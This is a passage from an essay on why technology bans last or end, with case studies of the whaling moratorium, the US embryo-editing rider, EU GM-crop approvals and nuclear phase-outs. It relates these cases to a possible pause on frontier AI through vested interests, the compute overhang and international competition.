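where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year, and that success would give people 1,400 more years on average, as Bostrom assumes. People with 40 years left would launch when the risk reached 19%, after about nine years. People with 60 years left would hold out for 13%, which takes nearly thirteen years. If others with 60 years left then took over, they would have the same threshold, and the date wouldn't move. For the delay to go on, each group needs a new reason, such as a medical advance that lengthens ordinary lives and makes people less willing to gamble with them.

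Competition among developers would probably cut such delays short, but Bostrom points out that under a tightly enforced global ban, development could not continue anywhere.

### Commercial whaling

The moratorium on commercial whaling is an unusually clear test of a supermajority rule, although whaling is an old industry rather than a new technology. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted 25 to 7 to set every commercial catch limit at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. The limits are in the treaty's Schedule, which contains the specific measures its members have agreed on (International Whaling Commission, 2025). Changing the Schedule takes a three-fourths majority, while a resolution takes only a simple one (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024*, 2024).

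The 1982 decision required the commission to assess its effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and to consider setting other limits. The commission didn't have to adopt new limits, and if its members couldn't agree on any, the catch limits stayed at zero.

The commission's Scientific Committee developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales hunters could safely take from a given stock. When the commission wouldn't adopt it in 1993, the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method the next year but refused to use it until members agreed on a system of inspection. They still hadn't agreed on one after more than a decade of talks.

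Opponents of the whaling moratorium came closest to ending it in June 2006, when they won a 33 to 32 vote for a declaration calling it "no longer necessary," according to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*. The moratorium stayed in place because lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. In 2018 the commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese plan to allow some commercial whaling and ease the voting rule. Support for the moratorium has since grown. In 2024 members voted 37 to 12 for a European resolution supporting it, according to EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*.

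These votes were on different texts, and governments may vote more freely when nothing binding is at stake. But if they are a fair guide to opinion, they suggest what would have happened to the moratorium under each rule:

| Year | For the ban | Against it | Lifting needs three-quarters (the actual rule) | Simple majority decides | Renewal needs three-quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
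| 2006 | 32 | 33 | stays | ends | ends |
| 2018 | 41 | 27 | stays | stays | ends |
| 2024 | 37 | 12 | stays | stays | stays, with no votes to spare |

So the rule may have saved the moratorium in 2006, but it hasn't been needed lately. At the commission's meeting in Hobart, Tasmania, in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that could have led back to commercial hunting. It had been withdrawn by the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026). OceanCare's *IWC70* attributes the withdrawal to strong opposition from many members. A resolution needs only half the votes, so its backers probably didn't have even that. In 2024, too, the sponsors of a draft on whaling and food security withdrew it because they expected to lose, according to Humane Society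 International.

The three-quarters rule also blocks new protections. In 2024 a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed despite a vote of 40 to 14 in favor, with three abstentions, according to World Animal News' *Denied Protection Again*. Kämmerer (2026) notes in *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026* that the proposal was one vote short. It would have passed if one opponent had abstained. Members rejected it again in Hobart.

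Whether the moratorium has outlasted its purpose depends on what that purpose is. If the aim was to let whales recover, the case for zero catch limits has weakened for some stocks, and OceanCare itself says that some populations have recovered. But many governments now object to killing whales at all, regardless of how many there are.

The ban has never covered every country. Norway formally objected to it, Iceland rejoined the commission with a reservation, and Japan left in 2019, so all three have hunted commercially without breaking it. Iceland may soon stop, as its government plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 to ban commercial whaling permanently, according to *Iceland towards ban on whaling* (Williams, 2026). Hunters there had killed 80 of their quota of 150 fin whales by September 2026.

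### The American ban on clinical embryo editing

The American ban on starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo expires every year unless Congress renews it, but it has lasted more than a decade.

In April 2015 Chinese scientists reported the first attempt to edit the genes of human embryos. That December, Congress added a paragraph, or rider, to the 2016 budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the FDA and may begin after 30 days if the agency doesn't object. The rider bars the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application that involves embryos with heritable genetic changes. Legally, the agency has never received the application, so the 30 days never start. Privately funded laboratory research remains legal, and in 2017 a team in Oregon edited embryos that it never intended to implant.

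Congress has kept the rider in every budget since. Members don't normally vote on it separately, as it is one paragraph in a long spending bill that also pays for things like food inspection. Lawmakers usually start from the previous year's text, and if they fail to agree on a budget in time, a stopgap law generally carries over the old conditions. The rider formally expires each year, but in practice it continues until somebody takes it out.

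In May 2019, a House subcommittee left the rider on embryo editing out of its draft, six months after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. The full committee put it back in June. That is decent evidence that enough members supported the ban to bring it back once they noticed it was missing. Many other countries have bans too. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly permitted it.

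American public opinion is more mixed. In a 2018 Pew Research Center poll, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth. But 65% said testing on human embryos to develop such techniques would be going too far.

The budget procedure matters more for a treatment that Congress hardly discussed. Some women carry faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, and pass on severe diseases to their children. Doctors can move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The rider blocks this treatment because the change is heritable: girls born this way could pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to their own children. In February 2016, weeks after the rider became law, a panel advising the FDA at its request concluded that careful trials could be ethical if they began with male embryos, which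 wouldn't pass the change on. The rider prevented the FDA from acting on that advice. Britain legalized the treatment in 2015, and ten years later doctors in Newcastle reported eight healthy babies. Congress might also have allowed an exception if it had voted on the treatment separately, but such a vote is unlikely while the rider is part of a large spending bill.

Scientists have also called for international moratoria with end dates. In March 2019, Eric Lander and 17 colleagues proposed that countries allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. One of them was Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call to pause gene splicing. After that period, each country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted others and judged that its own society broadly agreed. Governments never adopted this as a common rule. In May 2025, after the five years would have run out,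 three organizations of cell and gene therapy specialists called for a ten-year moratorium. This is weak evidence that temporary pauses tend to grow, because the second call came from different people and didn't extend an existing ban. The organizations also still had a reason for caution, since editing can cause unintended changes that a child would pass on.

The rider has therefore survived as a ban on embryo editing mostly because it has kept its support. That support may become harder to maintain, since at least two American startups announced plans in 2025 to work on editing embryos.

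### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union's halt on approving new genetically modified (GM) crops had no end date because no law established it. For more than five years after October 1998, the EU approved no new GM plants, although its rules still allowed companies to apply.

When a government objected to an application, national representatives voted on it, and larger countries had more votes. Approval required 62 of the 87 votes. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. Those five had 30 votes, so the other ten members could not reach 62. But if ministers failed to reach a decision, the law required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to approve the product itself. For years the Commission chose not to force approvals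 through, so political opposition kept the halt in place.

In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina filed a World Trade Organization (WTO) complaint against the EU over its halt on GM approvals. The new labeling and tracing rules applied from April 2004, and a month later, with ministers deadlocked, the Commission approved imports of a GM sweet corn. The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that six individual countries' bans on products the EU had already approved lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether GM products were safe. The general halt had ended before the ruling, but the complaint may have led the Commission to act sooner.

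The EU met the exit condition that the five governments had named, and approvals resumed within weeks, but mostly for imports. European livestock now eat large amounts of imported GM soy, while European farmers can grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. France, one of the five, banned that maize in 2008 even though its stated condition had been met.

More evidence didn't change this. In 2010 the Commission published a summary of 130 EU-funded research projects, which concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2014 ministers considered another insect-resistant maize, which its developers had first submitted in 2001. Nineteen of the 28 governments opposed it and five supported it. Because votes were weighted by country size, the opponents still fell short of the majority they needed to reject it, and the law again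 called for the Commission to approve it. The Commission never did. In 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation on its own territory, and 17 countries did so for all or nearly all of their land. Most governments' opposition to these crops explains the lasting restraint on growing them better than any voting rule does.

EU rules held back gene-edited plants even as opinion shifted. Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the 2001 law on genetically modified organisms, which legislators had written before the modern techniques existed. To exempt them, the EU needed a new law, which requires a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 55% of member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

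The European Commission proposed looser rules for gene-edited plants in July 2023, and Parliament backed the idea the following February. But the governments in favor lacked the votes they needed until March 2025, when Poland, previously an opponent, brokered a compromise that dealt partly with patents. Negotiators settled the final text that December. It treats plants with up to 20 small edits much like conventional ones, provided that breeders could have produced the same changes by ordinary means. Seed bags still need a label, and plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides don't qualify. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law. The new rules apply only after a two-year transition, so farmers will wait until at least 2028, a decade after the court's decision.

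## How interests, lost skills and built-up progress make restarting harder: the case of nuclear power

Some obstacles to lifting a ban can grow the longer it lasts, unlike a voting rule, which stays equally hard to satisfy. Companies arrange their business around the ban, regulators learn which decisions get them into trouble, and engineers retire. Progress in neighboring fields may also build up until a restart looks dangerous. Nuclear power is a good test of most of these obstacles because many governments restricted it and a fair number have since changed their minds.

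### How a policy creates its own defenders

Policies often outlive their reasons. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, point out that the usual explanation, lobbying by the people who benefit, is incomplete. If farmers are strong enough to keep a subsidy, they were presumably strong enough to win it, so they would have it today even if no earlier government had introduced it. The earlier decision matters only if living with the policy changes how much people will pay to keep it.

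Their answer is investment. Their model has two periods and one firm, which can work in either of two sectors but must pay to move between them. A policy raises the firm's profits in one sector but costs citizens more than the firm gains. In the second period, a politician decides whether to have the policy. He cares about both the country's total wealth and his own income, and only the firm can offer him money.

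Suppose the firm earns 10 in the ordinary sector. In the favored sector it earns 14 with the policy and 6 without it, and moving between sectors costs 3. A firm still in the ordinary sector would gain only 1 from the policy, because it would have to move first (14 − 3 − 10). A firm that had already moved would gain 7, because without the policy it would have to pay to move back (14 − 10 + 3). If the policy costs citizens 10, the net national loss is 9 when the firm hasn't moved and 3 when it has. A politician who will sacrifice three units of national wealth for each unit he receives would therefore ask 3 from the first firm and 1 from the second. Only the second firm would pay, because only its gain exceeds what the politician asks.

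Whether the policy exists in the second period depends entirely on whether it existed in the first. The amount the firm would pay always differs between the two cases by twice the moving cost, so if moving is free, the earlier policy has no effect. Bans should therefore last longest where people have sunk the most money into doing without the technology.

The result depends on the assumption that only the firm lobbies. Coate and Morris say that if citizens were organized too, they would outbid the firm. A ban on a valuable technology also has rich opponents. Some of the world's largest companies would at first oppose a ban on frontier AI, but they might not keep opposing it. After twenty years they would have found other business, some of which might depend on the ban.

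The model also implies that politicians who correctly expect a temporary policy to persist may refuse to adopt it, even if everyone would gain from it in the short run. Fear of permanence could likewise block a short AI pause that was worth having.

Krusell and Rios-Rull (1992), in *Choosing Not To Grow*, asked when a democracy would vote to keep out new technology altogether. People in their model live for three periods. To become a manager, a person must spend the first two working with one technology, and the skill is useless for any other. In each period, a majority decides whether the young may start learning the next, better technology. Managers of the old technology and people halfway through their training tend to vote no, because they want the young to work for them. The young vote yes, and older people who never specialized tend to join them, because they compete with the young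 for the same jobs and would like some of them to study instead.

In the 1992 version of the model, the economy either keeps growing or stops for good, depending on who has which skills at the start. Once growth stops, new trainees can only invest in the old technology, which gives them a reason to defend it. But Krusell and Ríos-Rull (1996), in *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth*, found long cycles instead. In that version, incumbents keep new technologies illegal until they leave the economy, and then innovation resumes. The same two economists derived permanent stagnation from one version and temporary stagnation from another, which is a good reason not to rely on either. The 1992 version also rules out compensating the losers, and it has a single line of technologies, so a vote against the next one stops all progress, whereas in a real economy typesetters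 can delay computerized typesetting while medicine keeps advancing.

Among proposals in American state referendums since 1900 that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, just under 80% of those that barely passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. The two groups were about equally popular at the time, so the vote itself seems to have made the difference. But there is little sign that the winning policies lasted by building up support. Mostly people stopped paying attention, and policies that stayed in the news persisted less. A ban on superintelligence would probably stay in the news, so it might persist less too.

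### Who gets the blame

A regulator who approves a reactor that melts down will have to explain the decision to the legislature, but hardly anyone except the applicant will complain when a regulator rejects a safe reactor, even if people die from the smoke of the coal plant that runs instead.

Blame of this kind pushes the required probability of safety above *L/(L + B)*, the threshold that weighs the full harm *L* against the full benefit *B*. A regulator who takes the blame for all of the harm but only for a fraction *k* of the lost benefit will wait for

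L / (L + kB)

If *k* is a tenth, the regulator demands 91% confidence instead of 50% when harm and benefit are equal, and 98.9% instead of 90% when the harm is nine times the benefit. In the second case, a regulator who starts at 70% confidence, with tests that an unsafe technology passes half the time, needs six passes in a row instead of two. So where good tests exist, lopsided blame causes delay but doesn't have to cause a permanent halt.

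It could still act as a ratchet, with restrictions easier to add than to remove. After an accident, officials write a new rule, and anyone who later proposes dropping it has to take responsibility for the next accident. Drug regulators have complained about this for decades. In 1974, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said he couldn't find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug.

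Regulators can also be blamed for delay, however. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up. Those patients knew they stood to gain, but most people who would have gained from a reactor that was never built don't know it.

American nuclear regulation is shifting too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating reactors in 1975, with no duty to promote them. In 2024 Congress told it to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the technology's benefits. *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the NRC has since approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, a compact design meant for factory production. A new rule also lets applicants reuse safety data from military and Energy Department reactors. *Nuclear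 Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) describes six bills on licensing, hearings and staffing that a House committee advanced unanimously in September. Politicians who want more electricity can evidently change a regulator's incentives, although in this case it took about fifty years.

### How an industry forgets

Building a reactor takes welders, inspectors, suppliers and managers who have done it before, and they leave when the work runs out. Much of what they know isn't written down. When the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret warhead material, in the 2000s, the people who had made it had retired and the old plant was gone. A new team followed the records, but the product failed because the original process had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important.

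In 2000, the economist Lanier Benkard estimated that Lockheed's L-1011 airliner factory kept only about 61% of its experience from one year to the next. At that rate, five years without work would leave 8% of it, and ten years less than 1%. Reactor builders may forget more slowly than aircraft workers, but they too probably lose most of their experience in the early years, until there is little left to lose. A country that stopped building fifty years ago is therefore hardly worse off than one that stopped twenty years ago. Both are roughly where the pioneers began, but with better textbooks and the option of hiring people from abroad.

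France shows that an industry can lose skills without any ban. It built most of its reactors in the 1970s and 1980s and began its last one of that era in 1991. When construction of the next, Flamanville 3, started in 2007, the state utility EDF expected to finish in 2012 for €3.3 billion. The reactor joined the grid in December 2024 and cost about €13 billion. An official review in 2019 listed a general loss of skills among the causes. Britain hasn't finished a reactor since 1995, also without a national ban. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs listed skills and supply chains among the things its new reactors will depend on, alongside regulation, finance and progress on waste, according to nuclear-news' *MPs Call For UK To End Uncertainty With New Nuclear Roadmap* (2026).

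South Korea's nuclear industry never dispersed. President Moon Jae-in adopted a gradual phase-out in 2017 and canceled plans for several reactors, but Korean companies kept building the ones already under way, at home and in the United Arab Emirates. His successor dropped the policy in 2022. The regulator approved two of the canceled reactors in September 2024, and construction began. The Emirates had never had a nuclear industry, but it got four working reactors by buying them from Korea. A country that has lost the skills to build reactors can likewise buy those skills from a country that still has them.

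### The overhang

Barnett argues that an AI pause could become harder to end because too much progress would build up during it. Chips keep getting cheaper, and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. If a pause stops people from using these to train frontier systems, the unused progress becomes an overhang, and the first developers to train after the pause could build systems far more capable than any that existed before it. Officials would foresee this jump and might extend the pause to avoid it, which would make the jump bigger and leave them even more reluctant to end the pause.

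The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, and one estimate that Barnett used, from computer vision, had the computing needed for a given result halving about every nine months. Taking two and a half years for chips, the same budget would go this much further after a pause:

| Length of pause | Cheaper chips only | Cheaper chips, and methods improving at full speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
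| 1 year | 1.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | about 400 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | about 165,000 times |

The figures for a real pause would probably be well below those in the right-hand column, because researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, and money and talent would go elsewhere during a long pause. A government could also raise the permitted size of systems in steps, so that nobody could use the whole overhang at once, though it would then have to keep enforcing limits after the pause had officially ended. A bigger jump need not be more dangerous if safety research has advanced in the meantime. Barnett's spiral happens only if fear of the jump grows faster than confidence in the safeguards.

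Nuclear power can't test the argument that built-up progress makes restarting harder. Most reactors under construction today descend from designs that engineers had developed by 1970, so little unused progress has built up. Losing skills also makes any built-up progress less alarming, because people need those skills to use it. If AI researchers move to other work and forget what they knew, restarting will be slow and expensive, and therefore less frightening.

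### Why American reactors became so expensive

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about a fifth. Utilities ordered around 40 reactors in 1973, only a handful a year from 1975, and none between 1978 and the late 2000s. They eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between the end of 1973 and 1978. Barnett treats this as effectively a ban, but whether he is right depends on how much of the decline regulators caused.

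Jessica Lovering and colleagues calculated in 2016 that reactors finished after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, typically cost nearly three times as much per unit of capacity as those finished before it, after adjusting for inflation and excluding interest. The argument that regulation drove up costs rests partly on timing. The analyst Charles Komanoff found in 1981 that real costs had more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, and he attributed most of the increase to expanding safety requirements. Rules changed during construction, so builders tore out finished work and redid it. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held up new licenses for about a year and ordered more changes.

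But orders collapsed several years before the accident. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but it grew less than half as fast after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities that had planned for the old rate no longer needed the nuclear plants they had ordered, and they canceled coal plants too. Interest rates also rose into double digits, which is ruinous for a project that earns nothing for ten years.

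Management mattered as well. Florida Power & Light built its St. Lucie 2 reactor in about six years, finishing in 1983, while other utilities under the same federal rules took twelve or more. In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision, made up more than half of the increase in reactor costs between 1976 and 1987. They also found that the cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of this increase. Some of the extra engineering and supervision must also have come from regulation, so these findings don't cleanly separate its effect from other causes.

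The causes also multiply each other's effects. At 10% interest, a six-year delay adds 77% to the cost of whatever the utility has already spent. If a rule change causes the delay and a central bank sets the interest rate, there is no correct way to divide the added cost between them. Regulation was probably a large cause of the rising costs and a smaller cause of the collapse in orders. To the extent that weak demand and later cheap gas kept utilities away, the lack of growth since 1990 is not a case of restraint.

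The next attempt suffered more from inexperience. In 2012 the NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia for both construction and operation, under a procedure that it and Congress had designed to prevent changes halfway through. But the builders started with unfinished designs, and the factory making the prefabricated modules delivered many of them late or defective. The reactors came online in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion instead of about $14 billion. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned a similar pair in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The second Vogtle reactor went noticeably more smoothly than the first, which suggests that a country can relearn the skills if someone pays the extra cost of the early projects.

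### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany's 2011 moratorium, Barnett's other nuclear example, drew on a plan that predated the Fukushima accident. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that banned new reactors and capped how much more electricity each existing one could produce, which would have closed the last in about 2022. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. The Fukushima accident began on March 11, 2011, and within four days Merkel had suspended the extension for three months and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down.

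During the three-month moratorium, the government asked two commissions for advice. The reactor safety commission found no reason to close the plants immediately. The ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, which the government accepted. On June 30 parliament voted 513 to 79 to close all the nuclear plants by the end of 2022. So the moratorium mainly ended an exception that was a few months old and returned the country to its earlier timetable.

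Later events are better evidence of a ratchet. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas became scarce, the German government kept the last three reactors running for an extra three and a half months, until April 15, 2023. In a poll that month, 59% of Germans thought closing them was wrong, but the owners didn't fight for more time. They had sued over the phase-out, accepted about €2.4 billion in compensation in 2021, and by 2023 had let staff go and planned the dismantling. The companies had adapted to a restraint that originally hurt them, much as Coate and Morris would expect.

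Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that Germany's replacement of nuclear electricity, mostly with coal power and imports, had cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, largely through deaths from air pollution. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the nuclear exit a serious strategic mistake in January 2026. By then, demolition crews had blown up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, a large nuclear plant in Bavaria.

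### Governments that changed their minds

Several governments have lifted, or are trying to lift, restraints on nuclear power. By early December 2026 their positions were as follows:

| Place | Restraint | Main trigger for the reversal | Status | New reactors since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | 1980 to 2010 | climate policy and aging reactors | new reactors legal, with state aid on offer | none |
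| Italy | 1987 to 2026 | energy security and rising demand | law passed, detailed rules still to come | none |
| Belgium | 2003 to 2025 | gas crisis after the invasion of Ukraine | two reactors extended to 2035 | none |
| Taiwan | 2016 to 2026 | power for chip factories and AI | vote won, restart under review | none |
| South Korea | 2017 to 2022 | change of government | new reactors legal | two under construction |
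| Switzerland | 2017, still in force | fear of power shortages | popular vote in February 2027 | none |
| Five US states | 26 to 43 years | closing coal plants, then rising demand | bans repealed | none |

These reversals happened mainly because doing without reactors became more expensive, and new evidence that reactors were safe played little part. A warming climate has revived interest in solar geoengineering in much the same way. The table also shows that repeal achieves little by itself. Of the countries listed, only South Korea is building reactors, and it had lifted its restraint after five years with its workforce intact.

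Sweden has had the longest time to use its renewed freedom to build reactors. After a referendum in 1980, parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010. A 1987 law, in force until 2006, forbade anyone to draw up plans or calculate costs for a new one. In 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to allow replacements. Over the next decade, operators built no reactors and closed four because those were losing money. A later government dropped the remaining limits on the number and location of reactors and offered loans and price guarantees for new ones. The state utility Vattenfall now plans small reactors at its Ringhals site, but the first probably won't run before the mid-2030s.

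Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and the country closed its reactors. Silvio Berlusconi's government set out to build new ones in 2009, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. Associated Press' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the Senate gave final approval to a new nuclear law on September 23, 2026, by 81 votes to 51. The law gives the government a year to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, but doesn't authorize any reactors. The government hopes for small modular reactors, which would cost an estimated €3 billion to €6 billion each. Michele Governatori of the think tank ECCO expects the new rules mainly to show how few private investors are interested. Support for nuclear power is strongest among Italians too young to remember Chernobyl, so generational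 turnover may have helped end this restraint.

In Belgium, the obstacle to reviving nuclear power is now the French company Engie, which owns most of the reactors. A 2003 law banned new reactors and limited existing ones to 40 years. After the invasion of Ukraine, the government decided to keep the two newest running until 2035, and parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025. By the end of that year the other five had shut. Engie had planned its exit, so the state is negotiating to buy all seven. According to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026), the prime minister has drafted laws for a compulsory takeover in case the talks fail. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that the two sides have since moved their target date for a preliminary deal to December 12.

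Taiwan's phase-out of nuclear power continued even after voters rejected it. The Democratic Progressive Party came to power in 2016 promising a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025, and wrote the goal into law. Voters struck that law down in 2018, but the government still refused to renew the reactors' 40-year licenses, and each reactor closed when its license ran out. In May 2025, the legislature allowed reactors to run for 60 years, but the change came days before the last one closed, too late to keep it open.

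In August 2025, 74% of voters supported restarting Taiwan's Maanshan plant, but the referendum failed because turnout was too low for the yes votes to reach the required quarter of the electorate. On November 28, 2026, a measure to abandon the nuclear-free policy passed with a smaller majority of 62%. That vote coincided with local elections, and turnout was 62.79%, up from 29.53%, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026).

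Taiwan's vote doesn't itself restart any reactors. *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (World Nuclear News, 2026) notes that it neither repeals the remaining legal provisions on a phase-out nor authorizes any plant to open. *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the cabinet insists on assured safety, a solution for waste, and social consensus. A determined opponent could argue for decades that social consensus was missing. But Taiwan hasn't dismantled the Maanshan plant, and Wu reports that it could be running again in two years. Japan also kept most of its plants after Fukushima. It shut down every reactor for nearly two years, but by the end of 2025 it had restarted 14 of its 33 usable ones. A country that keeps its old plants in working order can return to nuclear power for much less money than one that has to build new ones.

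Swiss voters may still keep the ban on new reactors that they approved in 2017, which lets existing reactors run for as long as they are safe. In June 2026 the lower house of parliament voted 108 to 57 to lift the ban, three months after the upper house did (TicinoNews, *Cade il divieto di costruire nuove centrali nucleari*, 2026). Opponents then submitted more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum (Le News, *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants*, 2026). Voters will decide on February 28, 2027 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*).

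Of the five American states in the table, Wisconsin repealed its ban first, in 2016, followed by Kentucky, Montana, West Virginia and Illinois. Illinois legalized small reactors before it legalized large ones in 2026. Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia are coal states that were looking for something to replace their old plants. The small modular reactor that the NRC has approved will be built in Tennessee, which never had a ban.

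Other restraints are still in place. Scotland's government uses its planning powers to block new reactors, although the British government wants to build some there. nuclear-news' *Tories vow to change law to override SNP on new nuclear power* (2026) reports that the Conservatives would take this decision away from the Scottish government. Under California's 1976 ban, the state may approve new plants only once the federal government has approved a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently, which it still hasn't done after fifty years.

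## How bans end through competition, and what a worldwide ban would change

Competition between countries is the main reason to doubt that a restraint will last forever. Most bans cover one country or a group of countries, so others can keep using the technology. California has banned new reactors for fifty years, but China has connected more than fifty to its grid since 1991, so the knowledge of how to build them is not at risk of being lost. If a technology makes the countries that use it richer or stronger, those that gave it up have a reason to return to it.

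### What a country gains by leaving

The strength of this pressure depends on the technology. Japan, Norway and Iceland kept hunting whales, but the countries that stopped didn't fall behind as a result. A country would find it much harder to abstain if its rival had a banned weapon, or a technology that doubled the rival's output.

How long a ban is likely to last also depends on how many countries could develop the technology and whether they decide independently. Suppose ten could, and each has a 1% chance every year of going ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten are still abstaining after fifty years is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. If they always act together, it is 0.99^50, or 61%.

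Leaving a ban isn't always tempting, though. In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues that when AI might kill everyone, the race to build it isn't always the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and eventually 10% if both hold back.

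The best choice then depends on how the government values the worlds in which people survive. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to a world that it leads, 0.5 to a world that its rival leads, and 0.75 to the shared world that would follow if both held back. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the government holds back too. If the rival races, coming first is worth 0.5 and coming second is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the government races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both racing or both holding back is stable once each side expects it.

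A government with the same values, facing the same 10% risk if both hold back, will race against a rival that is holding back if it thinks racing carries a risk below 32.5%. So the temptation to leave a ban grows as the apparent danger shrinks. If safety research succeeded and everyone could see it, an AI ban would become hard to maintain at about the time it stopped being useful. But one government that underestimates the risk could also break the ban much too early.

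### Cardwell's law

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues more broadly that rivalry protects progress. In Reason's *Creative Forces* (1993), he describes what he calls Cardwell's law, after the British historian Donald Cardwell, which holds that any society left to itself will be technologically creative for only a short time. *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress* (Mokyr, 1994) attributes resistance to innovation to groups that expect to lose from it and use politics to suppress it. His examples of leaders that lost their lead are Holland in the 17th century and Britain in the 19th.

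Technology kept advancing because other societies took over the lead. Mokyr compares this to a relay race and finds "safety in numbers" because, if enough states have independent institutions, one of them will probably welcome innovation when the leader turns against it. Rivalry also restrained rulers, since an inventor they mistreated could move to a competing country. In a later column for the economics website VoxEU, Mokyr writes that Galileo's banned books came out in Protestant cities, the *Dialogo* in Strasbourg in 1635 and the *Discorsi* in Leiden in 1638.

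Mokyr concluded that a single world government, no matter how enlightened, would eventually bring stagnation because nobody would be left to take over. He didn't think more rivalry was always better. Europe's competing states innovated at an unprecedented rate between 1850 and 1914, but then fought the First World War.

Cardwell's law is a generalization from a small number of societies, and a country that loses the technological lead doesn't necessarily stop innovating. Britain fell behind because Germany and the United States grew faster, but British scientists and engineers went on to develop penicillin and the jet engine. Political division also isn't enough to produce innovation. Mokyr acknowledges that India, the Middle East and Africa were divided for much of their history without having an industrial revolution. He attributes Europe's success to its combination of many governments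 with a single market for ideas. Scholars shared Latin and read one another's books, so an author banned by one ruler could still reach readers across the continent. Similarly, a country outside a technology ban can continue the work only if it has skilled people, money and customers.

### Japan's guns

Two famous cases seem to show large, unified states giving up a technology for centuries. The first is Japan, where Portuguese traders introduced guns in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted guns and largely closed the country to foreigners. In his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, the Dartmouth professor Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese had deliberately gone back to the sword. He thought this proved that people can control technology, and that an economy without growth can support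 a prosperous, civilized life. In *A Giant Step Back*, a 1979 review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, the reviewer wasn't convinced that an oddity from a closed feudal society at peace could prove either.

Later historians have questioned whether the Japanese gave up guns at all. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* treats the familiar account of Japanese weapons control as a myth. Villages in Tokugawa Japan had a surprising number of guns, which farmers used to scare off or kill animals that were eating their crops. People thought of these guns as farm tools for most of the period, and began to see them as weapons again in the 1840s, when masterless samurai and other armed men were causing disorder.

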